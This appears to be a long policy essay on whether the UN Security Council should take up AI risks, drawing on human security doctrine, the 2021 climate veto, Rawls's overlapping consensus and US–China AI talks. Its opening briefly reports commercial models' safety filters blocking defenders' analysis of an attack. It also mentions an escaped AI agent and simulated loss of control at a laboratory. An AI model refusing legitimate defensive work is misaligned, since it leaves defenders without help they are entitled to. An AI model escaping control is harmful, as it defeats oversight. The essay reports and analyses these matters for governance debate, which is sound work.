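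Fear can lead to rules that protect the wrong people. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If governments had banned such models out of fear, its investigators would have had a harder job. Alarming language is also a poor guide to what belongs before the Council. The Center on International Cooperation notes that in September António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". If inequality is an existential threat, the Council cannot use the phrase to decide which problems are its own.

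The reply is that a government that waits for proof of a catastrophe will wait until it has happened. According to UN News (2026), Guterres had already told governments "do not wait" when the UN panel launched its first report. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concedes that the incidents caused no significant damage, but argues that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The group has ranked this as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its forecast is not just a reaction to the events of July. The forecast may well be wrong, but governments can want early warning without accepting it, just as they can want radiation monitors without expecting another Chernobyl.

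How much evidence governments should demand depends on what they propose to do. Sharing incident reports does little harm if the fears prove exaggerated, and Delangue himself wants companies to disclose far more. Stopping a country's AI development would do great harm, and the July incident does not come close to justifying it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security research institute IST, offers a way to connect evidence and response through five warning levels, the highest of which is a fundamental compromise of control. IST also ran exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

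The Council would be too slow to run the emergency response to an escaped AI system. Since July, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alarm within 30 minutes. The Council took weeks to respond when the presidents of countries hit by Ebola asked for help. It could still help governments agree beforehand on whom to call, what to disclose and who has the authority to shut machines down.

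## Does human security bring every AI harm into the mandate?

Human security is the doctrine that security means protecting people's lives, livelihoods and dignity, not only states. Its broad version covers nearly every serious harm AI can do to people, including unemployment and discrimination. But it does not bring those harms into the Security Council's mandate, because UN members have agreed that human security involves no coercion and creates no new legal duties.

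The doctrine is attractive because it starts from what people worry about. A hiring algorithm that rejects someone unfairly is a more familiar danger than an escaped AI agent, and a Council that dealt only with escaped agents would seem remote from most people's lives.

### What the doctrine covers

The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which works mainly on poverty, introduced the idea of human security after the Cold War, when governments still thought of security mostly as the defence of territory. Its *Human Development Report 1994* distinguishes seven kinds of human security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. Personal security is safety from physical violence, whether by a foreign army, the police or a husband. Community security protects the groups people belong to, and political security means living in a society that respects basic human rights.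 The report's examples of human security include a disease that did not spread and "a job that was not cut".

UNDP thought that most people's insecurity came from daily life rather than the fear of a cataclysm. It wrote that the threat of collective suicide through nuclear weapons had always been exaggerated, whereas the threat of global poverty was "real and persistent". Someone with these priorities might want the Council to deal with unemployment caused by AI before AI catastrophe. The broad doctrine could therefore lower the priority of catastrophe as well as adding issues to the Council's agenda.

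UNDP, however, recommended a separate Economic Security Council rather than giving all this work to the Security Council. It held that armies cannot bring about human security.

Nine years later, the independent Commission on Human Security tried to state the idea more precisely in *Human Security Now* (2003). It defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" from threats that are both severe and widespread. The commission refused to list what belongs to this core because individuals and societies differ about what is vital. That reason is sensible, but a minimal world organization needs a short, fixed list that people with different values can accept.

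UN members agreed on a common understanding of human security in the General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), resolution 66/290. They kept the broad aims, including freedom from fear and want, but agreed that human security "does not entail the threat or the use of force or coercive measures" and adds no legal obligations. Governments remain mainly responsible for their citizens, and other countries help when asked. The Assembly also separated human security from the responsibility to protect, the doctrine on mass atrocities that supporters of the 2011 intervention in Libya invoked.

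Assembly resolutions do not normally bind the Security Council, so it could still find that a particular threat to human security is also a threat to the peace, but it would have to justify that finding under Article 39. A government that wanted sanctions over unemployment caused by AI could not get them by citing human security, because the agreed meaning of the term excludes sanctions.

Digital technology became prominent in work on human security only in the 2020s, according to UNDP's *Human Security in the Digital Context* (2025). UNDP's *New threats to human security in the anthropocene* (2022) has a chapter on the threats from digital technology, alongside others such as climate change.

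### Four AI harms under two versions

Supporters of human security disagree about which threats count. The narrow version is about freedom from violence, such as war, massacre and torture. The broad version adds freedom from want and indignity. Its supporters point out that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined.

If AI put a third of a country's office workers out of work, the narrow version of human security would not cover them, because nobody had attacked them. It would cover the violence if the unemployment led to civil war. Under the broad version, the workers would have lost their economic security, which UNDP defines as an assured basic income, usually from work and, as a last resort, from public support.

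Whether the narrow version covers AI surveillance depends on what a government does with it. It covers the use of AI cameras to find members of a minority so that the government can torture them. If the government uses the same cameras to catch people who don't pay their bus fares, only the broad version could apply. UNDP warns that systems that track migrants' movements and transactions can turn transit cards and mobile payments into tools of control.

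Algorithmic discrimination usually falls only under the broad version of human security. UNDP describes automated systems for hiring, lending and housing that deny people opportunities because of their postcodes or credit histories. Being unable to rent a flat is a real harm, but not a violent one.

Both versions cover the use of AI to kill large numbers of people. The narrow version adds little to what a minimal organization would do about AI anyway, because the organization could already treat a mass-casualty attack as a threat to peace and a campaign of torture as a gross violation of human rights. The broad version adds a great deal, mostly matters that parliaments, courts and labour ministries ordinarily handle.

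China made a similar distinction when the UN Security Council first discussed AI. In the Council's transcript, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), China's ambassador lists privacy, false information, inequality and disruption to employment as growing concerns, but he singles out misuse by terrorists or extremists as a significant threat to international peace and security.

### Too vague to set priorities

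In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the term "human security" "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He thought it gave little guidance to policymakers choosing between competing goals. He also grouped it with similar terms, including common, cooperative and comprehensive security. The vagueness was politically useful because governments and aid organizations with different aims could all support the same phrase. Paris suggested keeping "human security" as the name of a field of research.

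His criticism applies well to AI. If the Council had time to work on only one of two problems, pathogen design or biased lending software, the broad doctrine would not help it choose, because both count as threats to human security.

National governments manage to set priorities with equally vague aims, such as the public interest, but unlike the Security Council, they answer to voters for those priorities.

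### What calling something a security matter does

A different objection comes from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people, and the audience accepts this. The speaker can then justify measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as secrecy, emergency powers or skipping the usual debate. The theory doesn't deny that some threats are real, but the three generally prefer to deal with problems through ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

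An applicant rejected by a discriminatory algorithm may be able to sue, complain to a regulator or campaign for a new law. If governments treated algorithmic discrimination as a security matter, intelligence officials might take over decisions that courts and legislatures now make, and keep their reasons secret. The risk is even clearer with surveillance, because a government that declares AI a security threat has a new excuse to monitor the people who use it.

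Brazil raised a similar concern in July 2023, when it warned against over-securitizing AI. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, argued that AI, unlike other innovations with possible security implications, had developed mostly for civilian use, and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most. He therefore thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a matter of international peace and security. He considered the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, better suited to a long-term discussion.

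The security incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that it is premature to treat AI as a security issue, at least for the most capable AI agents. They don't affect Brazil's argument about work, credit or policing, which are civilian matters in the ambassador's sense.

Resolution 66/290 avoids much of the danger that securitization theory describes, because it gives nobody emergency powers. But the same limits prevent human security from enlarging the Council's mandate, since a doctrine without coercion cannot justify binding orders. If supporters of human security added coercion to such a broad doctrine, a body with no voters would be giving orders about nearly everything.

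### The people state security leaves out

Supporters of human security reply that the traditional approach ignores most of the people who suffer. By 1994 many conflicts were within countries rather than between them. A state can also be secure while its citizens are terrified of its police. UNDP finds that the harms of new technology fall most heavily on vulnerable and marginalized communities. A doctrine that protects only states would protect a government that uses AI to persecute some of its own people, but not the people it persecutes.

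This is a strong argument against a world organization that protects only states, but Habermas's organization must also stop gross violations of human rights, so it could act against AI-guided mass persecution without relying on the concept of human security. The argument works better for less extreme harms, such as routine discrimination, which his organization would leave to national governments even when they do nothing. People who suffer those harms do need help, but it can come from courts, national laws, human rights treaties and agencies like UNDP rather than the Security Council.

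### The climate vote of December 2021

Climate change shows how the Council reacts when members ask it to take up a diffuse harm. Ireland and Niger put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council (2021) on December 13, 2021, with 113 co-sponsors. It asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. It also asked him to report within two years on how climate change affected the security of places on the Council's agenda, and to check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training.

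The draft was very mild. It contained no finding of a threat to the peace, imposed no binding duties on states, and recognized the UN's climate convention and the Paris Agreement as the main forums for negotiating a global response. The United Nations' press summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention*, places the vote under Chapter VII, but the draft never mentions that chapter.

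Twelve members voted for the draft, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2021), contains their reasons.

Russia objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. It called the draft a ticking time bomb because climate change affects the whole world and could be used as a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda. China said the path from climate change to security risks was "far from clear" and warned against securitizing climate issues.

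India made the argument closest to Habermas's. It argued that countries had negotiated climate policy by consensus for almost three decades, in a forum that included all of them. If the Council took over, a few states, many of them the main historical emitters, could set policy as they chose. But the draft did not give the Council power over emissions, so India was objecting to what the draft might lead to rather than to its contents.

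Niger asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 if it should stay out of issues that another body, such as the World Health Organization, is competent to handle. This is a good reply to the claim that the Council was the wrong forum for climate change. The main COVID-19 resolution was mostly about ceasefires, but the climate draft was also mostly about the UN's work in conflicts.

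Russia claimed to speak for the 80 UN members that had not co-sponsored the draft. That exaggerated the opposition, because some of the 80 supported the draft. According to the International Crisis Group, France, Kenya and Vietnam backed it in talks but did not co-sponsor it, and all three then voted for it. France worried that a Russian veto would set back the Council's climate discussions. Kenya had wanted consensus. It also asked what the draft's supporters hoped to achieve in the Council when some of them had helped to weaken climate commitments in Glasgow a month earlier. It called on the Council to find the courage to deal with major emitters too.

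The veto did not remove climate from the Council's work. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) lists resolutions from that year that mention it, including those on Cyprus, Iraq, Mali and Somalia. China wanted the Council to keep addressing climate place by place, and joined Russia and India in proposing a separate text on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Krampe and de Coning expected the veto to delay formal recognition of climate change as a general theme but not to stop the UN's work on it from growing.

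A similar draft on AI and human security would probably do worse. AI is used almost everywhere, so Russia could repeat its warning about pretexts. Biased lending software is also much harder to link to war than drought is to fighting over water. The United States voted for the climate draft but opposes global governance of AI. It and China, the leading AI powers, both have vetoes. Poorer countries could reasonably ask, as India did, why those most responsible for a problem should decide what to do about it.

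The Council is more likely to act on AI harms in particular conflicts. If a militia used facial recognition at checkpoints to pick out members of an ethnic group, the Council could condemn the militia or impose sanctions without first agreeing that surveillance in general threatens peace.

### Would a severity threshold help?

Supporters of the broad doctrine might agree that the Council should deal only with the gravest threats to human security. The Commission on Human Security's words "severe" and "widespread" suggest such a threshold, which would exclude a biased hiring tool or layoffs at a single company.

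But such a threshold sorts harms by size, not type. If AI left hundreds of millions of people without an income, the resulting poverty might shorten more lives than a chemical attack. Mass unemployment would then meet the threshold, just as poverty did under the High-level Panel's broad definition in 2004. Counting only mass deaths would not solve the problem, since hunger and ordinary disease also kill millions. It would also discard the concern for livelihoods and dignity that distinguishes the broad doctrine from the narrow one.

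A harm's severity satisfies only the first of the four conditions for a security matter. Mass unemployment would fail the third, a shared prohibition, because an employer who replaces workers with software usually breaks no rule that all cultures recognize. Governments might tax AI companies, slow the use of AI, shorten the working week or pay people benefits, and voters in different countries could reasonably prefer different policies. Mass unemployment would probably fail the fourth condition too, since the Council cannot create jobs by imposing sanctions.

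A severity threshold can therefore keep the broad doctrine within a minimal mandate only when combined with the other conditions, which exclude most of what makes the doctrine broad. Human security is still useful for judging how grave a harm is, because the judgment then depends on how many people are harmed and not only on whether a state is in danger. If a government used an AI-designed pathogen against a minority in its own country, the harm would be grave enough for a minimal organization to act even if no other state felt threatened.

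## Can peoples with different values agree to prevent AI catastrophe?

Peoples with very different values can agree that nobody should cause an AI catastrophe, and to a large extent they already do. They agree much less about what anyone must do to prevent one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but fear of accidents motivated it more than shared principle did.

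In his later work, John Rawls explains why it matters whether people hold to a shared prohibition, the third of the four conditions, out of conviction or only out of prudence.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks how a free society can stay stable when its citizens disagree permanently about religion and morality. He thinks they disagree because moral evidence is complicated and people who have lived different lives weigh it differently, not because they are stupid or selfish. A state would have to use force to get everyone to profess one view of life.

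Rawls's solution is for citizens to agree only on a political conception of justice, which covers basic rights and fair procedures. Each citizen can support it for moral reasons drawn from their own wider outlook. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious believer might accept freedom of conscience because her faith teaches that belief must be free, while a follower of Kant might accept it because he values autonomy.

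He contrasts it with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits the parties. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they might tolerate each other, but either would have stopped once it became dominant. The two kinds of agreement therefore differ in whether each party would still keep to them if it became much stronger.

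Rawls thought a truce could turn into a consensus. People who have lived with toleration for a few generations may come to value it and find that their religion allows it after all.

### From citizens to peoples

Rawls applied similar ideas to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He did not expect every people to become liberal. A people he calls "decent" may have an official religion and no competitive elections, if it is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults its main social groups. Rawls argues that liberal and decent peoples would accept the same principles for dealing with one another, such as keeping treaties and going to war only in self-defence. His list of human rights is short, but it includes the right to life and the protection of ethnic groups from mass murder.

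A prohibition on causing mass death with AI fits easily into this scheme. But Rawls's agreement is among peoples who already meet a moral standard, and he leaves out "outlaw states", which go to war for their own advantage or violate basic rights. A world organization has to deal with the governments that exist, including permanent members of the Security Council that Rawls might not have counted as decent. His theory shows that very different societies could agree on principle, but not that today's governments do.

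### Agreement without a theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often need less agreement than Rawls asks for. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how people settle a particular question without settling the principle behind it. Two people may both support a law to protect an endangered species, one because she believes nature has value in itself and the other because the species might yield a medicine. They can pass the law without discussing their reasons. Sunstein also describes the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires.

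Governments could agree to ban the use of AI to design a plague without agreeing on why it should be banned. Diplomats could adopt such a ban quickly if it did not have to state shared values, such as a belief in human dignity. But such agreements are hard to extend. When a new AI capability appears that the ban does not mention, as would often happen, parties who never discussed their reasons may find that those reasons support different rules.

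### Four routes to one prohibition

People who start from individual rights can support the prohibition because of the right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, and that a government that fails to do so may be violating the right even if nobody dies. On this view, a developer that exposes millions of people to a serious risk of death wrongs them, whatever benefits it hopes to produce. The same view would also rule out some preventive measures, such as detaining programmers without trial.

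In Catholic teaching, life is a gift from God and no one may dispose of it at will. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. By this reasoning, a loss of control would be wrong even apart from the deaths, because people would have given up their own responsibility. Leo also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. The Catholic Church can't represent all religions, but others share its belief that human life is not ours to destroy.

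China's official statements come closest to a state-centred outlook, which puts the survival and authority of the state first. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for respect for national sovereignty. In Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government with this outlook has reason to fear an AI system that nobody commands, whatever its view of individual rights, because such a system would be a rival power on its own territory. But the government might dislike foreign inspectors nearly as much as it would dislike such a system.

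A welfare-maximizing outlook judges actions by how much good they produce for everyone affected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this outlook to technological progress in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argues that each year of delay loses a vast number of good lives that people could have lived in space, but that extinction would lose all of them. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

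These four arguments have the structure of an overlapping consensus, and people who hold three of them would still do so if their own group gained power. A Catholic, for example, would not start to find mass death acceptable because the church had gained influence. The state-centred argument is less dependable, because it gives a government a strong reason to prevent a loss of control that could destroy the government itself, but a weaker reason to renounce an AI-aided weapon that would kill only its enemies. A purely state-centred government may therefore have a more reliable motive to prevent loss of control than to renounce biological weapons, even though the law against biological weapons is much better developed than any rule on loss of control.

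### What people have agreed to so far

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They resolved to work together to understand the risks, while acknowledging that their policies might differ. The declaration is good evidence that governments with very different values accept that the danger is possible, but it does not oblige any of them to report an incident or stop a project.

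The UN General Assembly's resolution 78/265 of March 2024 has much wider support, since members adopted it without a vote. They called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is the kind of negative duty Habermas relies on. However, the resolution is a recommendation and covers only non-military AI. Most of it concerns using AI for development and sharing its benefits with poorer countries, so a government could support all of it without having thought about catastrophe.

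In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, called for AI red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. They wanted governments to agree on these by the end of 2026 and enforce them. The signatories suggested examples but left the choice to governments. They could commit only themselves, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a set of red lines.

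Surveys, mostly from the United States, show what people outside governments think. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data includes in a comparison of five surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is a lot of agreement for a divided country. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned, and neither figure measures how much people would give up to reduce the danger or whether they would let a world body decide.

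Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This suggests that people in Asia would be less willing to accept a slowdown. It does not show that they care less about catastrophe, since someone can be excited about a technology and still want protection from its worst effects.

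### Reasons for doubt

Much of this agreement is only on phrases. Nearly everyone supports "human control", but an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software has only formal control. One government might accept that as sufficient while another calls it a fraud. In Sunstein's terms, they would agree on an abstraction but disagree about the cases. The remedy is to ask whether governments can name an act that would break the rule. They can name one involving an AI-designed pathogen, but they have barely begun to do this for loss of control.

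Some people don't think the danger is serious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and think that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They worry that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would make society less able to withstand shocks. They don't reject the prohibition on causing a catastrophe, but governments that share their view may refuse to pay for preventing one, and a world organization needs governments to fund that work.

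Others accept some danger but see delay as the greater harm. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) holds that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths, which it compares to murder. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive. Since disease and old age will otherwise kill them, it compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Someone who counts only existing people could therefore accept a considerable risk of catastrophe that would be intolerable by the reasoning of his earlier *Astronomical Waste*. Maximizing welfare supports the prohibition either way, but how much danger it tolerates depends on whose welfare counts.

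Still others suspect that talk of safety protects whoever is ahead. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Such commentators can cite American statements. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a safety slowdown and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

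A self-interested person can still be right about a danger, but suspicion of their motives damages the agreement. If China believes that a safety rule exists to keep it in second place, it will see the rule as a competitive move and expect the United States to drop it whenever it stops serving American interests.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start again. In September, during Xi Jinping's return visit, they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

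The American and Chinese announcements differ over what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

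The larger gaps concern the channel's purpose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. A direct line also doesn't help if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

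Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

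Bessent is the only source for the most definite result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention such an agreement, and "major" can be interpreted in many ways. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

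#### A consensus or a truce?

The channel looks like a modus vivendi. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". That is a good prudential reason for having the channel. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is hard to find evidence that either government would accept a burdensome limit if it were far enough ahead to do without one.

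The channel is less than a truce, since neither side has promised to refrain from anything. The restraint on military AI would be a truce if China confirmed it.

The United States and China may still have some moral agreement about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Xi's talk of responsibility may be sincere. But they could both believe that nobody should cause a catastrophe and still cooperate on prevention only as far as it suits them. Governments often have mixed motives, and the only good way to find out which motive prevails is to watch what they do when the principle conflicts with their interests.

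### How much agreement a security mandate needs

A modus vivendi is enough for states to exchange warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 without sharing a view of justice. Each wanted to avoid a war by mistake, and neither lost much by talking. A world organization could collect reports of AI incidents on the same basis.

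Binding limits would be harder to maintain. Suppose the Security Council ordered every government to stop training a certain kind of model until someone could show that it was controllable. The order would matter most when one country believed it was about to pull decisively ahead, which is also when a truce is weakest. This problem is worse with AI than it was for sixteenth-century Christians, because a new model can change the balance of power within months.

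A toleration treaty protects the weaker side, but an AI system that nobody can stop threatens first the country that built it. If both governments understood this, self-interest would hold them to an agreement even as their relative power changed. But the leading country may convince itself that it can control what its rivals could not, and it will have strong incentives to believe so. Shared fear of losing control also does not help with AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks, where the stronger side might gain from breaking its word.

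Habermas justifies a limited world organization by duties that all peoples recognize. If two great powers agree on a limit on AI only because it suits them, countries left out of the negotiations, such as Brazil or Kenya, have no reason to obey it except the threat of punishment. A binding mandate therefore needs an overlapping consensus on the prohibition it enforces, at least among most of the peoples subject to it.

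Requiring the same depth of agreement on every method of prevention would be too demanding. The founders of the UN did not have such agreement in 1945, when the great powers insisted on a veto to protect their own interests. If Rawls is right that truces can grow into firmer agreement, an incident channel that works for ten years might do more to build consensus than another declaration. But a sender would first have to use the channel for a warning it would rather have kept quiet.

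## Where does preventing catastrophe become a choice of values?

Preventing catastrophe becomes a choice of values when people have to give up something else they care about to make it less likely. Banning the use of AI to design a plague takes nothing worth having from anyone, but slowing AI development means giving up money, military advantage and perhaps medicines. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about how much of these to sacrifice.

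A contested value question is one on which informed people of good will disagree because they rank goods differently, not because one side lacks facts. Many disputes about AI safety are not of this kind. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread gradually is a forecast that events could prove wrong. One can test whether a dispute is about values by imagining that both sides accept the same facts and asking whether they would still disagree.

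### What the shared prohibition leaves open

Even if everyone agrees that nobody should cause an AI catastrophe, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no one can build powerful AI at zero risk. Countries that understand a danger equally well can accept different levels of risk. For decades the Dutch designed the sea defences of their most populous provinces for a storm expected once in 10,000 years, while the United States rebuilt the defences of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina for a storm expected once in 100. Each country can set its own standard for floods because most of the victims of a bad decision would be its own citizens, but a country that accepts a high risk of losing control of AI accepts it for everyone else too.

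Restraint also burdens some countries more than others, even when the same rule applies to all. A limit on the largest training runs would currently restrict mainly American and Chinese companies. A ban on open-weight models would hurt poorer countries more, since they cannot build frontier models and may not want to depend on the companies that can. It is not obvious which rule would share the burden more fairly.

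A world body might also allow frontier development only by companies that have shown they can do it safely. This would favor existing developers, because only companies that already build such models have had the chance to show it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India has never joined and considers the treaty discriminatory. Whether people accept such inequality depends on whether they fear the spread of a dangerous technology more than domination by its owners.

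The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. An AI system that obeys a dictator perfectly is under human control. So is a model that manages a Kenyan hospital's records but can be shut down only by its developer in California, though Kenyans might reasonably feel they have no control over it. Peoples who all fear runaway AI may still disagree about whether the state, the developer, an elected parliament or the individual user should be in charge.

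Developers also have to decide what a model must refuse to do. Hardly anyone wants it to explain how to make nerve gas, but governments disagree about whether it should help a dying person end her life, help a couple choose among embryos, or help students organize a protest that the authorities have banned. An official who regards the protest as a threat to public order may sincerely call refusing to help the students a safety measure. If a world body kept a list of forbidden requests, even one confined to catastrophic dangers, some members would soon try to expand it.

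### An illustration: the one-year pause

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI development carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity. A one-year pause would cut the chance to 0.5% by giving researchers time to make the systems safer. It would also delay medicines that AI would have helped to discover, and 5 million people would die waiting for them. Suppose also that everybody accepts these figures.

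Someone who reasons by expected value multiplies the number of lives at stake by the probability of losing them. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point saves 0.5% of 800 million lives, or 4 million in expectation. The pause would lead to 5 million deaths, so she rejects it. A second person counts each death in a catastrophe as one and a half deaths. This raises the 4 million to 6 million, so he accepts the pause.

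| | Carry on | Pause for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a catastrophe | 8 million | 4 million |
| Deaths from delayed medicines | 0 | 5 million |
| Total, all deaths counted equally | 8 million | 9 million |
| Total, catastrophe deaths counted 1.5 times | 12 million | 11 million |

Any weight above 1.25 gives his result. Neither of them has the facts or the arithmetic wrong.

More research would not settle the disagreement between the expected-value reasoner and her opponent. She can object that the last person to die in a catastrophe matters no more than a patient who dies for lack of a medicine. She might add that in 199 cases out of 200, the pause would prevent nothing and 5 million people would die because of it. He can reply that averages are a good guide to repeated decisions, but humanity faces this one only once and might not recover from losing. He could also say that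 losing a tenth of the world's people at once would destroy things a death count leaves out, such as whole communities and languages.

Another position is to compare what each person stands to lose instead of adding up lives. The pause lowers a healthy person's risk of dying in the catastrophe by about 1 in 2,000, but it means death for a patient whom the delayed medicine would have cured. Someone who compares losses this way might side with the patients even if the pause saved more people on average.

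Real estimates would be far less certain, and some disagreements would be about the estimates themselves. If the pause cut the risk to 0.3% instead of 0.5%, it would save 5.6 million expected lives, and the expected-value reasoner would change her mind. But uncertainty doesn't remove the choice of values. When experts offer a wide range of estimates, governments have to decide how cautious to be, and that depends on which mistake they would rather make.

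### Lafont on atrocities and curable disease

The pause requires weighing deaths in a catastrophe against deaths from disease. Habermas makes the world organization responsible for stopping mass killing and leaves global economic questions, including severe poverty, to bargaining among the great powers. The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticizes this split in *Pluralism and Global Justice* (2011). She finds two versions of the world organization in his writings. One pursues all the UN's human rights goals, including the economic conditions they require, while the other only stops aggression and mass crimes such as genocide. Because Habermas tells the organization to avoid redistribution, Lafont thinks he is left with the second. Under that version, the powers might decide to end severe poverty, but justice would not oblige them to.

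Habermas relies on negative duties, but Lafont replies that stopping a genocide requires other countries to do a great deal, including risking their soldiers' lives. If mass killing can create such a demanding duty to act, she sees no reason why other mass deaths cannot. In her view, atrocities are so terrible because people cause them and the victims neither deserve them nor can defend themselves. She thinks outsiders have a duty to act because they could prevent harm that the victims are unable to prevent.

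Her best example is AIDS, which was killing about 3 million people a year when she made the argument. A 1995 trade agreement gave drug companies twenty-year monopolies on new medicines, which kept poor countries from making cheap copies. Thirty-nine companies sued South Africa over a law that allowed such copies. They dropped the case after pressure from the South African government and the European Parliament, and a petition signed by 300,000 people from more than 130 countries. This dispute over patents provoked the kind of worldwide moral outrage that Habermas expects wars and massacres to provoke.

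Habermas would answer that trade rules, like climate policy, need democratic backing. In Lafont's reconstruction, he worries that a world organization that settled such questions in the name of human rights would be passing off a social-democratic programme as law. He also made a partial concession in a 2007 reply to critics, which Lafont quotes. It gives the General Assembly the task of debating the principles of justice that should guide the great powers' bargaining, including what people need to make effective use of their rights. Lafont welcomes this but points out that principles can guide bargaining only if they rule out some bargains.

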